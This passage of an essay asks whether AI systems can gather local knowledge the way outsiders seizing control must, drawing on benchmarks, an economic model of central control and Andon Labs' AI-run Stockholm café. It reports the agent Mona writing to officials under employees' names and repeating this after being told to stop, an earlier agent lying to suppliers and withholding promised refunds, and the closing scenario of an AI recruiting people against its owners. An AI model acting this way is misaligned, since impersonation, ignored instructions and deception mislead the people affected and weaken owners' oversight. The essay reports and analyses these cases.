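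The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for another 45.3%. On questions about government and civic affairs, which were among the hardest, models gave both accounts only 12.0% of the time on average. That average includes some very small models, so the best ones presumably did better. Models gave both accounts more often when the less common account appeared on more web pages.

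A model that gives only one of two conflicting birth dates may still have stored the other, since a question about a birth date does not obviously call for both. But an outsider choosing between factions could be worse off with one confident account than with no answer, because nothing would warn the outsider to look for the other side.

### Differences between countries

A model's accuracy also depends on which country a question is about. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, nearly all of them about population and health statistics. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. No model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any of the five languages tested. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the Nigerian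 average by 9 points, so language mattered less than the country.

They then tested one model, Claude Opus 5, on all 54 African countries. It answered 98% of the questions about politics correctly and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about official statistics. A newcomer relying on such a model would therefore have the names of leaders and capitals from the start, which roughly fits the acquisition view. The missing figures on births, deaths and incomes would matter more to someone trying to tax or govern a country than to someone trying to seize its capital.

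The Nigerian result comes from a narrow sample, because 81 of the 100 answers are in a single survey report. A model that had learned the figures in that report would have done much better. Afolabi and colleagues think the models missed the figures because the figures appear in tables inside PDF files, while training text is mostly ordinary prose. They expect that letting models look up the official tables would solve the problem, but did not test this.

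Other evidence suggests that models' accuracy depends on both geography and the type of fact. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian material. In *LocalBench* (2025), a test cited by Afolabi and colleagues, models scored 56.8% on narrative questions about American counties but less than 15.5% on numerical ones.

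### How far searching helps

Kandpal and colleagues had shown that a model can use a rare fact once it has the right page, but finding that page is harder for some places than for others. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four AI systems that search the web about 1,901 news events from nine countries, all too recent to be in the models' training data. For simulated local users, 41.3% of the news from the search engines came from domestic outlets. The AI systems' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, or roughly 30% to 38%.

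Kerche and colleagues counted sources but did not check whether the answers were right. A local newspaper is not necessarily more accurate than a foreign one, since its owner may have ties to local politicians. On accuracy, they cite an earlier experiment in which Google search slightly improved a Gemini model's answers about different cultures but also made the model more likely to choose stereotyped answers. In another experiment they describe, models scored 4 points lower when they worked from news articles in several languages instead of English translations.

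Searching therefore seems to help somewhat with published facts, but the most local sources are hard to find. *LocalBench* includes questions whose answers appear in county newsletters, neighbourhood forums and municipal reports, which search engines rarely index completely. These sources are at least online, and every event that Kerche and colleagues used had at least five mentions in a database of world news. A police chief's debt to a moneylender probably has no mentions there, so to learn about it an AI system would have to realise that it should ask, and then find somebody to ask.

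The line between knowing a fact and looking it up may also become less clear. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) kept most rare knowledge in a separate bank of parameters, from which a small model fetched only the part relevant to the question. For the chemical elements mentioned least in its training text, an ordinary model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time. Adding fetched memory, which increased the model's size by about 10%, raised this to 83%. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that an organisation could build such a bank from its own records. A head office could then copy the organisation's local knowledge, provided that somebody had recorded it.

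### When central control pays

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out what would happen to firms if AI made local knowledge easy to copy. In one of their examples, a headquarters works with two café managers. Each manager can work to learn what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Whoever owns a café can keep using it if the manager and headquarters fall out, so ownership gives a manager more bargaining power and a better reason to make the effort.

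Two numbers, λ and α, determine the result. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. α is the share of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that the manager could produce alone.

The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every possible order of joining. Let v be the value of a little extra effort when one manager works with headquarters and one café.

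1. In one order out of six, the manager joins second, just after headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, the effort then adds λv. If the managers own their cafés, it adds only v.
2. In half of the orders, the manager joins before headquarters. A manager who owns the café can still produce αv alone, while one who does not own it produces nothing.
3. In the remaining third, the manager joins last. What the effort adds is then the same whoever owns the cafés.

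Central ownership therefore gives the managers better incentives if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, so coordination has to make the managers' effort more than 60% more valuable. If the managers can produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership also improves headquarters' incentives, so it can still be more efficient when λ is below this threshold.

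All this assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know, which Hayek thought impossible for much local knowledge. To represent his view, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which cannot be transferred. Owning the other café then adds nothing when headquarters works with only one manager, so the gain from coordination no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership contributes v/6 to a manager's incentive, compared with v/6 + αv/2 for local ownership. Local ownership is therefore better whenever the manager can produce anything alone.

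Another version of the model limits how many sites headquarters can handle at once. For a chain of 100 similar cafés with α at 0.2, λ would have to exceed about 12 to favour central control if headquarters could handle only ten cafés at once, but only about 1.2 if it could handle all of them. AI could therefore favour central control both by making knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process more of it.

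### Does AI make local knowledge transferable?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI is already doing both. Software can turn paper archives into searchable records. It can learn some tacit skills by analysing transcripts or experts' eye movements at work, much as two colleagues of Scott's physician worked out how he recognised syphilis. It can also find patterns that nobody local knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find such things in its sales data.

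Their evidence comes mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. They also cite findings that firms and industries investing heavily in information technology tend to become more concentrated.

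Most of these changes happened before large language models existed, and chains may also have grown because they could buy goods for less or because private-equity firms bought up small competitors. The Walmart and Mrs. Fields examples show that a head office can take decisions away from local managers once it has detailed data. But shops collect that data automatically at the checkout, and customers rarely have a reason to falsify it.

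Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give several reasons why control might remain local. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in some situations. Messages take time to travel, which matters in combat and on Mars, where a signal to Earth and back can take more than 20 minutes. Laws may require a human to make the decision, and people may prefer that.

They also cite Kandpal and colleagues as evidence that machines do poorly on rare facts, though they expect this human advantage to shrink. The newer tests suggest that it already has for facts on Wikipedia. For unpublished facts, their prediction depends on whether the people who know those facts will write them down, say them aloud or let a machine observe what they do.

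### When the source is an opponent

In the model, the three parties first agree on the form of ownership, and the best form is the one that produces the largest total to share. A manager whose knowledge is about to become transferable stands to lose bargaining power, but a firm can compensate for that with a bonus or a better job. A provincial governor dealing with an invader has less reason to expect compensation. He might be safer if the invader still needed him, so he could reveal what he knows a little at a time or withhold whatever would make him replaceable.

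The model also assumes that any information managers transfer is true, although they may put in too little effort. As an invented example, suppose λ is 2 and α is 0.2, so central control easily passes the threshold of 1.6. If a fifth of the local reports are false, and coordination based on a false report achieves nothing, the average value of λ falls to 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, which no longer exceeds the threshold. In Afghanistan, acting on a false report could also create new enemies, which would lower the average further. Headquarters cannot use the model to work out what share of its reports is false, because that depends on what the sources want and whether anyone can check what they say.

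The model also assumes that managers cannot join forces without headquarters. This is reasonable for two cafés in a franchise, but less so for conquered people. In 1857 Indian soldiers from many garrisons rebelled together, and in 1929 women across south-eastern Nigeria organised through their markets. Both groups used connections that the British neither controlled nor understood well.

Finally, an outsider seeking power may not care about maximizing total value. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition identifies when central ownership would make a firm and its managers jointly better off. A conqueror could seize control when that condition fails and still gain, as long as it took enough of the value that remained. The warrant chiefs, for example, were useful to the British even though they served most of the people under them badly.

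## An AI manager opens a café in Stockholm, 2026

In April 2026 an AI agent began managing a real café, unlike Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's hypothetical ones. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, that it can use without a person approving each step. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up with ten employees, tests agents by giving them businesses to run. It rented premises in Vasastan, a district of Stockholm, and put an agent called Mona in charge. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the company gave Mona the lease, some starting capital and the task of running the café profitably.

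The café shows how well an agent that starts with no local contacts can get ordinary local facts when the people who know them are happy to help. It can't show whether an AI system could get its way against opposition, because nobody in Stockholm was trying to defeat Mona.

### The set-up

Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, reportedly the 3.1 Pro version, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. By June, Andon had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently to compare how the two models managed the business. According to Business Today (2026), Mona worked in cycles of roughly 30 minutes and was dormant in between. It emailed suppliers, interviewed applicants by voice call and sent the staff instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The payment company Worldline (2026) says, on a page advertising its terminals, that Mona also analysed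 live sales data from the café's card terminal.

Andon's instructions to Mona were short. The AI was to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which carries an Associated Press story.

A screen in the café showed a starting budget of 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. The Associated Press put it at a little over $21,000, and neither figure comes with an explanation of the difference. People also did some important work for Mona. Andon chose the premises, signed the lease and formally employed the staff. One of Andon's employees, who lived nearby, looked after the till and the technical equipment. She rarely came in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), because Mona was meant to manage without her.

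### What Mona worked out for itself

The lease was enough to get Mona started. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which retells Andon Labs' own report of 4 May, says Mona turned the lease into a prioritized list of tasks. The urgent ones included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, designed a menu and opened accounts with wholesalers.

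Mona also recognised that the café needed people to make the coffee, and advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed. About 30 people applied. Mona rejected those with doctorates and hired two baristas. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, had four years' experience. He first thought the advertisement was a joke because it had appeared on 1 April, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

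All this took a few weeks, as the acquisition view would predict. Swedish authorities publish their requirements and accept applications online, and wholesalers want new customers. Mona knew enough about how cafés work in general to know which questions to ask. The café opened on 18 April.

### Mistakes that a question would have prevented

Mona failed sometimes because a fact it needed was unavailable, sometimes because it didn't ask for an available fact, and sometimes because it had the facts but lacked the legal standing to act on them. Local knowledge was unavailable only in the first case, which seems to explain few of the mistakes that Andon and journalists have reported.

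In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes Andon's report on his blog, also lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and nine litres of coconut milk among the purchases. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

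Either barista could have told Mona in a minute that there was no stove. They answered questions quickly and truthfully, had no reason to mislead it, and cost nothing beyond their wages. Mona could also have checked their answers against a photograph of the kitchen. Local knowledge was about as easy to acquire on demand as it ever is, but Mona placed the order before asking anyone.

Some of the missing facts were in Mona's own records. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), she told the Associated Press that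 Mona completely forgot old orders once they had dropped out of that window. This failure resembles the gap between storing and recalling rare facts, except that a simple list of past orders would have fixed it.

Other mistakes came from failing to pass information on. Mona booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the café was locked and the driver had no key or door code.

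The application for outdoor seating needed a drawing of the street, which Mona had never seen. Mona made up a sketch and sent it to the police, who returned it for revision. Anyone outside the café could have photographed the street, and an Andon employee lived nearby, so this too was mainly a failure to ask. The mistake did little harm, because Mona revised the application and got the permit. Guessing and waiting for a correction can be an easy way to learn from an office whose job is to correct forms. It would be much more dangerous with an enemy, who could leave the mistake uncorrected and exploit it.

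Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. When Mona made a mistake, it often sent a supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. He thinks a person should approve anything such an agent does that affects outsiders. That would probably have stopped the sketch, but it would have required a human manager, which Andon was trying to do without.

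### Signing without a legal identity

Most people in Sweden prove who they are online with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) calls it by far the country's largest method of electronic identification and notes that many people have become very dependent on this one commercial operator. This dependence makes BankID a chokepoint in the same sense as SWIFT.

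Mona is not a person and couldn't have a BankID. It couldn't lawfully borrow one either, since Länsstyrelsen, the Swedish county administration, warns that using someone else's is forgery and could in theory lead to two years in prison. Knowing more about Stockholm would not have changed this. Mona reportedly got round it by choosing suppliers that didn't ask for BankID, and the police service for outdoor seating permits didn't require it. An outsider without legal standing may therefore still be able to do a lot, but only with offices and firms that don't check for it.

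Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon employee, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. Andon told it to stop, but it then did the same under another colleague's name. It may have lost the instruction or applied it only to the first colleague; it isn't clear from the published accounts which. In either case, Mona already knew which office to write to and what it wanted, and it used its colleagues' names to gain the standing of a person whom officials could hold responsible.

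An earlier Andon agent, which ran a simulated vending-machine business, promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Such behaviour could make it harder to get information later, because an official or supplier who discovers the deception has less reason to answer questions honestly.

Mona always had a company behind it that could sign a lease and other documents, and be held responsible for a case of food poisoning. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names a Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. Anyone who wanted to stop Mona could have gone to that company without knowing anything about how the agent worked.

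### Facts that were unavailable

When the café opened, nobody knew how many people would come once the novelty had worn off. Mona had no earlier sales to consult, and the baristas couldn't have told it, so it could only find out by opening the café and counting customers.

Sales data also omit what customers wanted but couldn't buy. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June, she asked for a cinnamon bun, but Mona hadn't ordered any, so the reporter bought a latte. The till recorded only the latte because it had no way to record the request for a bun. Only Grzelczak knew about the lost sale, and Mona wouldn't learn of it unless he mentioned it or Mona asked.

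By then Mona was asking more often. Grzelczak said that it had been relaxed under the first model but now checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered buns. It asked this even though the café sometimes had no buns to sell. Mona also agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he pointed out that they went bad before anyone bought them. He had told Farrant, in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, that Mona was a surprisingly good boss who gave him a lot of freedom to voice opinions and add to the menu. That freedom probably brought Mona information that a stricter manager would have missed.

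The most important local judgement may have been whether a café on that street could make money at all. Andon had decided that before Mona received the lease.

### Sales and costs

The café was still not making a profit in November (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). The published figures come from different sources and don't always measure the same thing.

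| Time in 2026 | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First week after opening | About 50 to 80 customers a day | Newsbeast |
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor in revenue, about $4,700 | PYMNTS |
| Mid-May | More than $5,700 in sales so far, less than $5,000 of the budget left | Republic World |
| June | 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor left | Nextgov/FCW |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days | Tuutti |

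Early revenue depended partly on publicity. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the revenue for the first two weeks includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. Mona negotiated them competently, but an ordinary new café would probably not have received such offers.

By June the café had lost about 94% of its starting money, though this makes Mona's management look worse than it was. Much of the money went on one-off setup costs, according to the Associated Press. If the budget also paid the $13,000 deposit, that would explain more than two-fifths of the fall, and a tenant normally gets a deposit back. Needless supplies such as napkins, gloves and tinned tomatoes could hardly have cost most of $16,000, though Landymore blames them for using up the budget. Mona may have done more damage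 by missing its main wholesaler's deadline five times in the early weeks, because each time it had to place an expensive emergency order with a grocery delivery service.

The November figures are harder to excuse. Customer and purchase counts aren't directly comparable, since one purchase can cover several people, but trade had clearly fallen a long way. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. Model companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so an agent that checks every box of supplies costs more to run. Fewer than ten purchases a day would almost certainly not cover a barista's wages either. The café was still open five months after its money had nearly run out, so Andon has presumably covered the losses.

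None of this shows that a person would have done better. Andon has not given a human manager the same money and premises, and many new cafés lose money in their first year. Business Today mentions poor signage, which could have kept customers away whoever was in charge. The change of model also makes it hard to say which system was responsible for what. PYMNTS describes a 5 a.m. delivery in the first weeks that brought a barista in on his day off, and this may be the same delivery that Nextgov/FCW reported in June. If so, Gemini made the mistake, even though GPT-5.5 was running the café when the reporter heard about it.

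### The San Francisco shop

Shortly before the café, Andon opened a similar business in San Francisco called Andon Market, which sells games, books and household goods. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon formally employed.

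Luna made many of the same kinds of mistakes as Mona, including errors in staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) takes its title from one of those orders. The company had moved to a different country and trade, and Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude rather than Gemini, so the resemblance suggests that unfamiliarity with Stockholm was not the main problem. But the same company built both agents, so a weakness in its software could have affected both. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely.

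### Hired eyes and hands

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands in the physical world. If it worked well, an agent could have someone photograph a street or wait for a delivery in a city where it had no staff. The site has claimed many sign-ups, but there is much less evidence of completed tasks. Signing up takes a few minutes and shows only that a person is willing to consider an offer, not that agents are placing orders, that the person will turn up, or that the work will be good.

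The baristas are better evidence, because they worked for Mona for months and did far more than their job required. Mona messaged them late at night and asked them to buy supplies with their own credit cards on their way to work. One came in on a day off to receive a delivery that Mona had mistimed. They also noticed things that Mona had no means of detecting.

Strangers hired for a single errand would have less reason to take such trouble. An agent could check one person's photograph of a street by paying a second person to take another, but a guard could lie to both people about his loyalty. The agent would also depend on the website and the payment company, as Cortés depended on his interpreters, and either could close its account.

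People can also say no to an AI. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept its code into a shared program, and the maintainer refused.

The baristas might have refused more often if Mona had been their real employer. Andon paid their wages and had told them what the experiment was for, so following Mona's instructions meant doing what Andon wanted. An AI system acting against its owners would have to find people who would work for it without a company behind it, and whom the owners could not tell to stop.
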